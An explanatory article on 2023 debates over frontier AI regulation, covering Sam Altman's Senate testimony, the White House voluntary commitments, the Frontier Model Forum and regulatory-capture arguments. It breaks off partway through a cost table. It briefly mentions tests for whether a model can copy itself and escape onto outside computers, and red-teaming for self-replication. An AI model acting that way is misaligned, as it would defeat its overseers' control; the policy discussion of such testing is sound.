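# AI safety advocates and the frontier labs' calls for regulation in 2023

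## What AI lab leaders asked for and promised in 2023

In 2023 the heads of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems asked the US government to regulate them. In May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, told a Senate subcommittee that developers of the most powerful models should need a government licence. In July seven companies made public safety promises to President Biden's administration, and a few days later four of them founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Many people who had long warned about the dangers of advanced AI took this as support for their cause. Others saw rich firms trying to shape the rules to suit themselves. The argument intensified in 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a binding safety bill in California that safety groups had sponsored. It continues because it affects how far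 campaigners should rely on the stated views of an industry they want to constrain.

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can do many kinds of task. They were still new to the public in early 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Congress had passed no law written for either, so what the companies did about safety rested largely on voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that no law obliges a company to keep. Binding rules are legal duties backed by penalties or other means of enforcement. Most of the later dispute was about the difference between voluntary commitments and binding rules.

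### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law called three witnesses: Altman; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer at IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the methods behind chatbots. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) includes the transcript and the witnesses' written statements.

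Altman was most specific in reply to John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, who asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English that they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed:

1. A new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", check that the developer met safety standards, and take the licence away if it did not.
2. A set of safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
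3. Audits by independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency, who would report whether a model met the stated thresholds.

His written statement was milder. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested that the government "consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold, along with incentives for developers to comply in full. Registration is a much lighter duty than licensing, because a developer only has to tell the government what it is doing rather than wait for permission that can be withdrawn. Altman also wrote that companies should test their models internally and externally before release and publish the results, that a wide range of experts and organisations should help set and update the standards, and that governments should consider oversight across borders. He did not propose a new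 US agency in the written statement or name any test that a model would have to pass.

Altman endorsed the agency in response to senators' questions. Marcus had already told Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, then asked Altman whether the best course was a licence from an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about that and agreed that the agency should be able to put a developer out of business by withdrawing its licence. When Kennedy later asked his question, Altman listed the agency first. The boldest of his three proposals therefore came partly from the senators. A company's prepared text is probably the better guide to what it will work for after a hearing, and Altman's left Congress free to choose a register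 instead of licensing.

Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so vast a technology. Altman replied that he wanted licences as models approached artificial general intelligence, a loose term for systems that match people across most kinds of mental work, and not for what models could do at the time. He added that this might take a long time. By that standard, OpenAI's existing products would not have needed a licence.

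Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, pressed Altman on where the threshold for licensing should fall. Altman thought the easiest approach was to require a licence for any developer that used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model, with the government adjusting the threshold as training methods became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to define. Asked for examples on the spot, he named a model that could persuade or manipulate people into changing their behaviour or beliefs, and a model that could help someone create new biological agents.

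Altman wanted to spare smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold. Open-source developers publish their models for others to use and change. When Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman said the United States might slow its own industry so much that China or another country moved ahead, and that the rules might put a burden on small firms that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He did not want to exempt the rest completely, because people could still do great harm with a smaller model.

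Altman gave a less reassuring answer to Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat who worried about corporate concentration. He said that only a small number of companies would ever be able to train the most advanced models, because of the cost, and that this had benefits as well as dangers, since regulators would have fewer developers to watch. Critics soon accused OpenAI of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. Altman had explicitly asked Congress to leave small firms alone, but he was also comfortable with having only a handful of companies at the frontier.

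Altman gave advocates of strict rules less of what they wanted on two other questions, a pause in training and legal liability. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked about an open letter that had called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman thought the letter had the wrong frame. He said that audits, adversarial testing and safety standards that a model must meet before training were what mattered, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. (The transcript prints some of these replies under Hawley's name.) Hawley also argued that Congress should simply let people harmed by AI sue its makers in federal court. Altman seemed to believe that they already could, and he agreed that clearer laws would be good. He could describe a licence in detail, but when Durbin had asked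 about liability earlier, he had said that he did not yet know the right framework and wanted to work it out with Congress.

The other two witnesses proposed different triggers for regulation, with Altman's based on a model's capability and Marcus's on the number of people exposed to it. Marcus called for a safety review before widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and gave a hundred million users as an example of the scale he meant. A company would have to make a "safety case", an argument to qualified outside scientists that its product's benefits outweigh the harms. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and public money for research into more trustworthy AI. Under his plan, a successor to GPT-4 with no new dangerous abilities would have needed a review before release to the general public, though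 it might not have needed a licence under Altman's.

Marcus criticized the companies more harshly than Altman did. He summed up the large firms' preferred plan as "trust us" and asked why anyone should, given the money at stake and OpenAI's growing dependence on Microsoft, its main investor. But he also said that, from where he sat next to Altman, Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent in a way that television could not convey.

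Montgomery wanted the law to govern particular applications of AI, most strictly where the stakes are highest, as in credit or law enforcement, and to leave the underlying technology alone. IBM called this "precision regulation". Companies would tell people when they were dealing with a machine, disclose what data they had used to train a model, and assess high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public. When Graham asked whether the country should have an agency for the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." She conceded that some tools might need a licence, and later told Booker she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. IBM mostly sold AI to other businesses, so regulating particular uses but not general-purpose models would have distributed the burden quite differently from Altman's proposal.

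Durbin said he could not recall when representatives of large corporations had come before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and he noted that many senators had built careers on the opposite message. This was why the hearing seemed so unusual, but Durbin had treated two companies' incompatible plans as a single appeal. One company had just asked for a licensing regime, while the other thought regulating the technology itself would be "a serious error". Montgomery also told him that IBM's position was years old. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, observed at the close that plenty of industries tell Congress they favour rules and then object to every actual rule. He sensed that the witnesses' willingness this time was genuine, but he had only their words to go on, since no bill was before them.

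### The White House commitments of 21 July 2023

Two months later the companies made promises of their own. The White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments, which it published under three headings. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In brief, the companies promised to:

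**Safety**

1. Carry out internal and external red-teaming of their models. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and the companies agreed to look at biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias and discrimination.
2. Share information with one another and with governments about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards, and "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for common standards.

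**Security**

3. Protect the unreleased weights of their models (the learned numbers that make a model work) against hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.

**Trust**

5. Develop watermarks or other markers so that users can tell when audio or images come from AI.
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and proper uses of each major new model, including the safety tests carried out.
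7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Where a pledge mentioned particular models, it applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The text listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 among the models that a new one would have to exceed, so those pledges did not cover the systems the public was already using. Some pledges were also more precise than others. An outsider could in principle check whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it, but the seventh pledge, which commits the companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", is so vague that it would be very hard to break.

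The commitments covered part of what Altman had proposed in May. The list of dangers for red teams to examine resembled his dangerous-capability tests, and both included self-replication. But the companies set no pass mark, and none of the eight pledges obliged a firm to hold back a model that did badly. The pledges included external red-teaming instead of independent audits, and they did not require companies to get a license. Fortune (2023) reported that day that some pledges called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

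*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a summary of the deal by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, likewise found no terms on enforcement or compliance. But it noted that a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving consumers, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC had used that power over broken promises before. The pledges therefore carried some legal risk, but only if the FTC chose to bring a case and could show that a company had broken its promise. Several of the pledges were loosely worded, which could make that hard to show.

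Both the companies and the White House presented the voluntary commitments as an interim measure. The companies intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The administration was also drafting an executive order and promised to pursue bipartisan legislation. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, records those plans and classifies the commitments as a document enacted by a private-sector company. In September eight more companies joined, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). People came to dispute whether the pledges prepared the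 way for law or took pressure off Congress, and how well the companies kept them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023, five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. In their joint announcement they listed four aims. The Forum would advance AI safety research, including independent and standardised evaluations of what models can do. It would identify good practices for developing and releasing frontier models and explain the technology to the public. It would share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies. It would also support the use of AI against large social problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, the same examples given in the eighth White House pledge.

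The Forum fits the second pledge closely, although the White House text names no particular body. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the commitments but were not among the founders. Other organisations could join if they developed frontier models and showed a strong commitment to safety. The founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones in existence, so membership would always be limited to the few companies able to build them. They gave the Forum no power to punish a member or stop a release, and no government had a seat in it. The Forum could produce standards, but a company that ignored them would face no legal consequence unless a regulator adopted them.

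### Regulatory capture

All three events raised suspicions of what political economists call regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, presented at a 2024 conference on AI ethics, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a bad law that industry did not influence is not capture, and neither is a law that industry lobbied for if it serves the public.

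Capture can make rules either more costly or weaker. The older idea, barrier-raising capture, goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971. It occurs when established firms back costly rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. For example, if a licence to train a large model required a twenty-million-dollar audit, OpenAI could pay but a start-up could not. If the audit did little for safety, OpenAI would have gained a protected market at the public's expense. In weakening capture, firms steer policy towards feeble rules, self-regulation or no rules. A company might, for instance, persuade legislators to raise the computing threshold in a safety law until its own models fall below it. Marcus described both kinds when Welch asked him about the perils of an agency. He warned that government might appear to act while "nothing really happens", and still impose enough paperwork to keep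 out the little players.

Most public talk of capture in 2023 was about regulation that would raise barriers to entry. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. The team held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Only three interviews touched on firms using AI policy to affect competition, and in one of them the expert dismissed regulatory barriers to entry as irrelevant when a single training run may cost a billion dollars. These are the opinions of a small group, partly recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and they indicate only which danger informed observers took more seriously at the time, not which one came about.

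Most of the interviewees also did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured yet. That follows almost directly from defining capture by its outcome. In 2023 Congress had enacted no licensing regime, so a claim that Altman's testimony was capture could only be a prediction. The prediction is hard to test because the two forms of capture would lead firms to act differently. A firm that wants to raise barriers to entry should support strict and expensive rules when a legislature takes them up, while one that wants weaker rules may praise regulation in general and fight the particular bill. The public interest is also in dispute. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only the prevention of harm came up in nearly every interview.

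### Who counts as an AI safety advocate

AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for policies to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as its use to make biological weapons or a loss of human control over very capable systems. Two of the best-known groups in 2023 were the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter that Hawley asked about, and the Center for AI Safety, which published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI two weeks after the hearing. Civil-rights and consumer groups also wanted binding rules on AI, but they campaigned mainly on discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs, and many distrusted the emphasis on catastrophe.

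The line between safety advocates and others was not clear. Marcus signed the open letter, though he told Hawley that he had done so "spiritually, not literally", and most of the harms he described to the Senate were present ones such as disinformation and bad medical advice. Altman expressed the advocates' central fear by signing the extinction statement, but he also ran a company with a commercial stake in whatever rules followed. Advocates had to decide how much weight to give each fact.

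## Why safety advocates welcomed the labs' support, and how far they relied on it

In 2023, most of the established safety groups used the labs' support while also asking for binding law. No group set out its full reasoning in one document, but an argument can be pieced together from their statements that year. People who build a technology have something to lose by calling it dangerous, so lawmakers should listen when they do. Their warnings also let a senator raise the danger without looking foolish. Senators can hold the labs to their public promises, and a bill is more likely to pass if the companies it covers are not lobbying against it.

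### The argument for working with the labs

Courts give extra credit to a statement that damages the person who makes it, because few people would invent one. By the same reasoning, a warning about AI from the head of OpenAI should count for more than one from a campaigner. Not everyone agreed that the warning damaged OpenAI. When the lab chiefs signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction at the end of May, the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ended with the question of whether it was a marketing ploy. Saying that a product might end the world also implies that it is very powerful, which investors may like to hear. The lab chiefs also risked little by signing, because the statement bound no company to any rule. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning a statement that carries little risk for the speaker and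 so reveals little about what the speaker will do.

Some other signatories were more plausibly speaking against their own interests. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, had resigned from Google the month before. He had held back from criticising any company while he worked there, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Hinton's signature was probably stronger evidence about the danger than Altman's.

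The labs' agreement seems to have made the subject easier for officials to raise. The day after the May hearing, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on defence and security policy, published comments by its researchers (CNAS 2023). One of them, Bill Drexel, found it remarkable how receptive the politicians, executives and experts in the room had been to regulation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, all three witnesses at another Senate hearing in July had signed the extinction statement, and several speakers at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI mentioned the threat to human existence. In September the president of the European Commission repeated the statement's central phrase.

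It is hard to say how much of this the labs caused. Senators had used ChatGPT or heard from constituents who had, and scientists without a product to sell had signed too. Many voters were also already worried. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a recent poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The labs' support could also give advocates an answer to anyone who dismissed the worry as ignorance of the technology.

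The case for written promises had support from outside the safety movement. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the content of the July commitments a mixed bag. But he also said, according to the news site Common Dreams, that voluntary efforts help show that guardrails do not end innovation. A company that has already agreed to test its models for help with biological weapons cannot easily tell Congress later that such testing would ruin it. This only works when the promise is precise, and the July pledges contained no precise promise about the decision to release a dangerous model.

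*The Landscape of US AI Legislation*, a September 2023 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that two bills to regulate technology companies had broad support in both parties in 2022, but neither came to a vote after the industry spent $37 million lobbying against them. By the month the newsletter appeared, industry leaders were publicly supporting AI regulation. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had just endorsed a framework by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley that included an independent licensing body. When Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, asked a room that included more than a dozen chief executives whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand.

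Raising a hand in support of regulation committed nobody to much. Hawley complained that "nothing is advancing", none of the AI bills in Congress had reached a vote, and Ted Cruz, a senior Republican, had come out against regulating AI. Support in principle also did not mean support for a particular text. A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write, pointed out in *Reverse Regulatory Capture* that OpenAI had lobbied in the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" class, which carries strict legal duties.

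Advocates also had few better options in Washington. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause in training, but Caleb Withers of CNAS judged after the May hearing that a blanket pause was a nonstarter. Discussion had moved quickly to standards, licences and audits. Anyone who wanted a legal limit on frontier models in 2023 could push for a pause that few in Congress would take up, or for rules that a lab chief had just endorsed before a Senate subcommittee.

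### What the Center for AI Safety did

Advocates could respond to a lab's call for rules in three ways. They could repeat or praise it without conditions, welcome it but insist that law must follow, or reject it as insincere or too weak. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy, mostly repeated or praised the labs' calls in May and gave them a conditional welcome in July.

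The Center for AI Safety already wanted enforceable law before Altman testified, and it had doubts about the labs. In a newsletter that spring, it wrote that AI developers could ignore the government's existing guidelines, and it looked forward to "a solution with more teeth". Its director, Dan Hendrycks, was one of more than 50 experts who signed a letter asking the European Union to bring general-purpose AI under its AI Act and to make developers liable for harm.

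The same issue described how competition was changing the companies. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic because they feared that OpenAI's focus on products came at the expense of safety, but Anthropic was now turning to products itself. It planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any then available. The Center concluded that competition made it hard even for developers who cared about safety to put it first.

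The Center for AI Safety showed little of this scepticism in its account of the hearing. About a week after Altman's testimony, it told its readers that he and Marcus agreed on the need for a federal agency, and, like Marcus, it compared the agency's work with the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. It argued that leaving companies to set their own standards had already led to harm, such as malware and voice-cloning scams. It sided with Altman and Marcus against Montgomery of IBM, who had said that existing regulators could handle AI in their own fields. It explained Altman's licensing plan much as he had presented it.

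The Center also relayed a proposal that OpenAI had published the day before, under which companies would begin to follow safety protocols that an international agency could later make binding. It did not mention OpenAI's commercial interest in any of these rules. Google's former chief executive had said that outsiders could not understand the technology well enough to regulate it, and the Center took some comfort from senators asking AI leaders for advice, which it thought weakened this objection. A critic of regulatory capture would probably have seen those requests as a reason for concern.

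The extinction statement followed on 30 May. The signatories declared in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" other dangers of that scale, such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as executives from Microsoft and Google. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. The Center's press release listed the three lab chiefs first among the notable signatories and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

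Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Fortune observed that the Center's 22-word statement had hardly more nuance, but it did not mention a pause. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, who had signed the pause letter, did not sign the statement. The Center gained the lab chiefs' signatures by leaving out any policy, but as a result a signatory could later oppose every AI bill in Congress without contradicting the statement. In the press release, Hendrycks called for more, including guardrails, new institutions and global action, but the lab chiefs had signed only the statement.

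On the day of the White House announcement in July, the Center for AI Safety strongly supported the commitments in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, commended the seven firms, and hoped that binding and detailed commitments would follow. A few days later, the Center wrote in its newsletter that voluntary pledges "cannot replace legally binding obligations" and that these ones did not stop a company from publishing a powerful model for anyone to alter. Meta had just released Llama 2 with a report on its safety features, and within a week someone had published an "uncensored" version. The Center wanted companies to accept legal liability for damage, share their training data and fund more safety research. It also noted that no company had promised to withhold a model that crossed a "red line" of dangerous capability.

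### The researchers at CNAS

CNAS's staff were security analysts, not campaigners, but several worked on a project called AI Safety and Stability, and they shared the safety groups' concern about the most powerful models. In CNAS's comments on the May hearing, Withers wrote that policymakers who doubted Altman "should call his bluff" and direct regulation at the most advanced models, as Altman had asked. This would burden only a handful of very well-resourced labs.

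The advice applied whether or not Altman was sincere. If he was, OpenAI would help Congress get its rules, and if he was not, his objections to a bill would reveal that, although Congress would have to write one first. The advice assumed that the rules were worth having. Someone who believed that licensing would protect OpenAI from its rivals could reply that passing it would give Altman what he wanted. Withers's point about the handful of rich labs only partly answers this, since such rules may still deter a company that hopes to become one of them.

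Two of Withers's colleagues were more guarded. Josh Wallin thought Altman's support for licences, audits and clearer liability matched what other experts recommended, but he wanted to know what measure would decide which companies needed a licence, and who would be liable once outsiders had modified an open model. Michael Depp expected the argument over the details to be much more acrimonious than the hearing. Each senator had a different worry, such as bias, jobs or war, and he feared that, as with cybersecurity and social media, everyone would agree that AI was a threat but not on what the threat was, and no law would pass.

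CNAS published its own proposals to the White House on 20 July, the day before the companies made their commitments. Its *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (2023) focused on frontier systems and covered safety research, evaluations around a model's release, and the role of regulators.

On 24 July, CNAS's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) went through the White House announcement line by line. Paul Scharre, the think tank's director of studies, called the commitments "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. Tim Fist thought them meaningful because the seven companies included most of those able to build a frontier system, but he wanted companies to have a way to prove they had kept each promise. He saw a big difference, especially in security, between doing something on paper and doing it well enough to matter.

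Scharre and Withers criticized the wording. The companies had agreed to release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. Scharre called this line a gaping hole because it still let a company publish its weights on purpose. Withers regretted that the watermarking pledge covered sound and images but not text, the main output of the most powerful systems.

ITIF, a think tank with other priorities, praised the same commitments for being voluntary. In its *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance on Managing AI Risks* (2023), Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar argued that such "soft law" suits a fast-moving technology because governments and companies can write and revise it much faster than legislation. Legislators could therefore treat the commitments as a reason to pass a law or as a reason to wait, and the advocates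 who praised them could not control which.

### The paper that lab staff and policy researchers wrote together

The closest collaboration of the summer was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper published in July with 24 authors. Seven of them, including three of the six leading authors, listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Others came from universities, law, and policy groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and CNAS. The paper notes that being listed as an author did not mean that a person, or their employer, endorsed every claim.

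"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It argued that such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a widely used model, and the abilities can spread quickly when someone copies, steals or publishes a model. Meta's first LLaMA model, for instance, was on several public websites within a week of its limited release to researchers.

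Their remedy had three parts, and each could start as a voluntary scheme and later become law:

1. Experts from inside and outside the industry would develop safety standards and keep revising them.
2. Governments would gain a view of what developers were doing, through registration, reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
3. Regulators would make developers comply, by fines and other penalties or by requiring a licence to release a model and perhaps to train one.

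"Frontier AI Regulation" argued that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient. It considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities and said it could be an excessive burden on the systems of the day, which is close to what Altman had told Senator Hirono. A footnote cited the May hearing among calls for licensing, along with the head of RAND, a research institute, who wanted government approval before anyone could freely share the most capable models.

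They also anticipated the charge of capture, warning that regulators who know less than the companies they oversee are easier to capture and that regulation can increase the power of established firms. They suggested consulting many interest groups, relying on independent experts, and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry, and they raised the possibility of subsidies for smaller developers. These passages were a small part of a long paper, but they show that people who worked with the labs in 2023 were aware of the problem.

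Some safety advocates thought *Frontier AI Regulation* gave away too much. One critic, in a LessWrong post with the same title, was glad the paper existed but found it unambitious. The critic objected that it proposed licensing half-heartedly, had nothing on when a developer should stop training, and relied on penalties after the fact. For a danger that might kill everyone, the critic wrote, a single case of non-compliance was too many. The critic also believed that the authors had toned down a concern about human extinction that most of them held.

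Two co-authors replied. Justin Bullock, who did not speak for the whole group, agreed that the proposals were not ambitious but said they were not meant to be. He had wanted to find common ground among people from labs, universities and non-profits, and he thought it significant that they had agreed on as much as they did. Markus Anderljung, one of the lead authors, believed the world would need stronger versions of the paper's proposals, which might, for example, require cloud providers to check that customers buying large amounts of computing power were licensed to train with it. He thought the paper was valuable mainly because a fairly broad coalition was making the case for regulation, and he accepted weaker recommendations in exchange. He added that loud calls from industry for onerous rules could backfire, because people might assume the companies had ulterior motives.

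The broad list of authors on *Frontier AI regulation* partly addressed that problem. It showed that companies were not the only ones making the case for regulation, but seven of the authors worked for companies, which gave sceptics reason to think that the companies had helped to write the paper. OpenAI published the abstract and the list of authors on its own website, and the LessWrong critic took this as partial endorsement.

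Jess Whittlestone, another leading author, worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group. In its *Paper launch*, she wrote that the stakes were too high and the industry's incentives too mixed to rely on voluntary compliance, and that companies had "a clear conflict of interest" in setting the terms of their own regulation. She thought critics who called licensing anti-competitive had a reasonable point, but she still expected some form of it to be necessary. She wanted to combine it with competition law and with liability that would apply even to a developer who had met every licence condition, so that licensing did not become a box-ticking exercise.

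She used one of the labs' promises in this way. Three of them had pledged to give the UK government early access to new models, and she welcomed this as a step towards requiring companies to report on any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then took him back, contributors to the paper wrote in Lawfare that the turmoil had shown the shortcomings of self-regulation.

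### Advocates who distrusted the labs or wanted law at once

Much of the wider safety community stood somewhere between the Center for AI Safety and the LessWrong critic. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, was very happy with the July commitments. He called them a "modest, but necessary, step" and hoped they were the beginning of a much longer path. Ee and O'Brien were more cautious. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an article for GovAI's blog, they wrote that the pledges might turn out to be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation" and that it was unclear how much force they would have without new legislation.

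Ee and O'Brien also noted that the companies had not explained how test results would affect decisions to release a model. Outside experts might test an early version, for example, and never see the version the company sold after further training.

Civil-rights and consumer groups asked for much the same thing. The Center for Democracy & Technology called the commitments a welcome step and asked for enforceable accountability. So did the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2023), which wanted Congress and regulators to impose "meaningful, enforceable guardrails". These groups differed from the safety advocates more in whom they thanked. The Center for AI Safety thanked the companies, while EPIC expressed appreciation for the Biden administration and added that voluntary commitments were not enough "when it comes to Big Tech".

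People from this second camp also objected more strongly to how the government was making policy. After the May hearing, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, former leaders of Google's ethical AI team, told the Washington Post that lawmakers should not be too deferential to industry, according to the newsletter of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In July Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of technology companies' power, rejected a closed-door process with corporations that ended in voluntary safeguards, according to NTD's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, and Other Tech Firms Agree to AI Safeguards*.

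Safety groups rejected the labs outright less often in their official statements that summer. Most of those statements came from professional organisations that wanted to be heard in Washington, and they probably understate how much individuals who wanted training to stop distrusted the labs.

### How much this amounts to reliance

Advocates relied heavily on the labs for attention. The Center for AI Safety titled its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", but the New York Times put industry leaders in its headline, and the Los Angeles Times named Hassabis and Altman as notable signatories. Without the lab chiefs, the Center would still have had a respectable letter from scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. It would probably have received less coverage. But the lab chiefs' involvement also meant that many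 readers first encountered the extinction argument as something AI companies believed.

There is little evidence that advocates relied on the companies' promises as a substitute for law. In the weeks around the July announcement, the Center for AI Safety, Scharre and Whittlestone all wrote that binding rules were needed. Ord described the commitments as a beginning, while Ee and O'Brien left open whether they would help or hinder a law. The Center had asked for enforceable rules before any lab chief testified, so it did not take the idea from Altman. The best evidence of reliance on the companies is the Center's uncritical account of Altman's testimony in May, but there too the Center was promoting a regulator with legal powers.

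It is harder to judge whether advocates relied on the labs to keep supporting regulation, because public statements seldom disclose a group's plans or private conversations. The strategy needed the companies at least to stay neutral when a legislature took up a bill. Withers, Anderljung and Whittlestone had all allowed that the companies might be insincere or self-interested. But none of the organisations that praised the companies publicly said it would withdraw its praise if they lobbied against a binding rule, or described how it would pass a bill over their opposition. A test was already approaching in California, where Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced a bill of intent along the lines of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework in September 2023 and brought forward SB 1047 the next year.

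## The charge that the labs wanted regulatory capture

Safety groups ended 2023 waiting to see whether the labs would support a real bill. Many critics thought they already knew why the labs were asking for regulation, but they disagreed on the reason. Free-market writers and supporters of open-source AI said OpenAI wanted licensing to keep rivals out. Accountability critics, who want technology companies to answer for the harm their existing products do, said the labs were offering rules on future models to escape rules on present ones. People use "regulatory capture" for both complaints, which correspond roughly to capture that raises barriers to competitors and capture that weakens regulation. It is hard to address both at once, because a licensing scheme that exempted small developers and existing models would reassure the open-source camp but confirm the accountability critics' suspicions.

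### How a licence could keep rivals out

On the day of the Senate hearing, Rowe (2023) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Testimony* that some critics saw Altman's proposal as a ploy to stop rivals from growing strong enough to displace OpenAI. Samuel Crombie, a former product manager at Microsoft AI, and Jack Nicastro of the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, later made the case at greater length on Econlib, an economics website. They argued that OpenAI's change in 2019 from a non-profit into a company with capped profits gave it a reason to seek rents, meaning profits above what a competitive market would allow. Constant innovation is an expensive way to keep profits high, and they thought OpenAI hoped to do it more cheaply by having the government limit the number of competitors.

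The argument has four steps:

1. Much of the cost of getting and keeping a licence is fixed, so a small firm pays about as much as a large one.
2. Large firms can absorb that cost and many small ones cannot, so some small firms leave the market or never enter it.
3. The agency will know less than the firms it licenses, so it will lean on their expertise and write rules that suit them.
4. OpenAI could foresee all this, and asked for licensing to gain the protection.

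Examples from other industries support the first step. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, relays two from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies in the United States must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective, and large established firms bear the expense far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which Congress meant to make banks safer, also had high fixed costs, and many smaller banks left the business. These rules may still do more good than harm overall, and so might a licence that reduces competition.

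To illustrate the second step with invented figures, suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in audits, tests and lawyers for a developer of any size, and that two firms each keep 20 per cent of their sales as profit.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $1,000 million | $20 million |
| Profit without the licence | $200 million | $4 million |
| Cost of the licence | $10 million | $10 million |
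| Cost as a share of sales | 1% | 50% |
| Profit with the licence | $190 million | a loss of $6 million |

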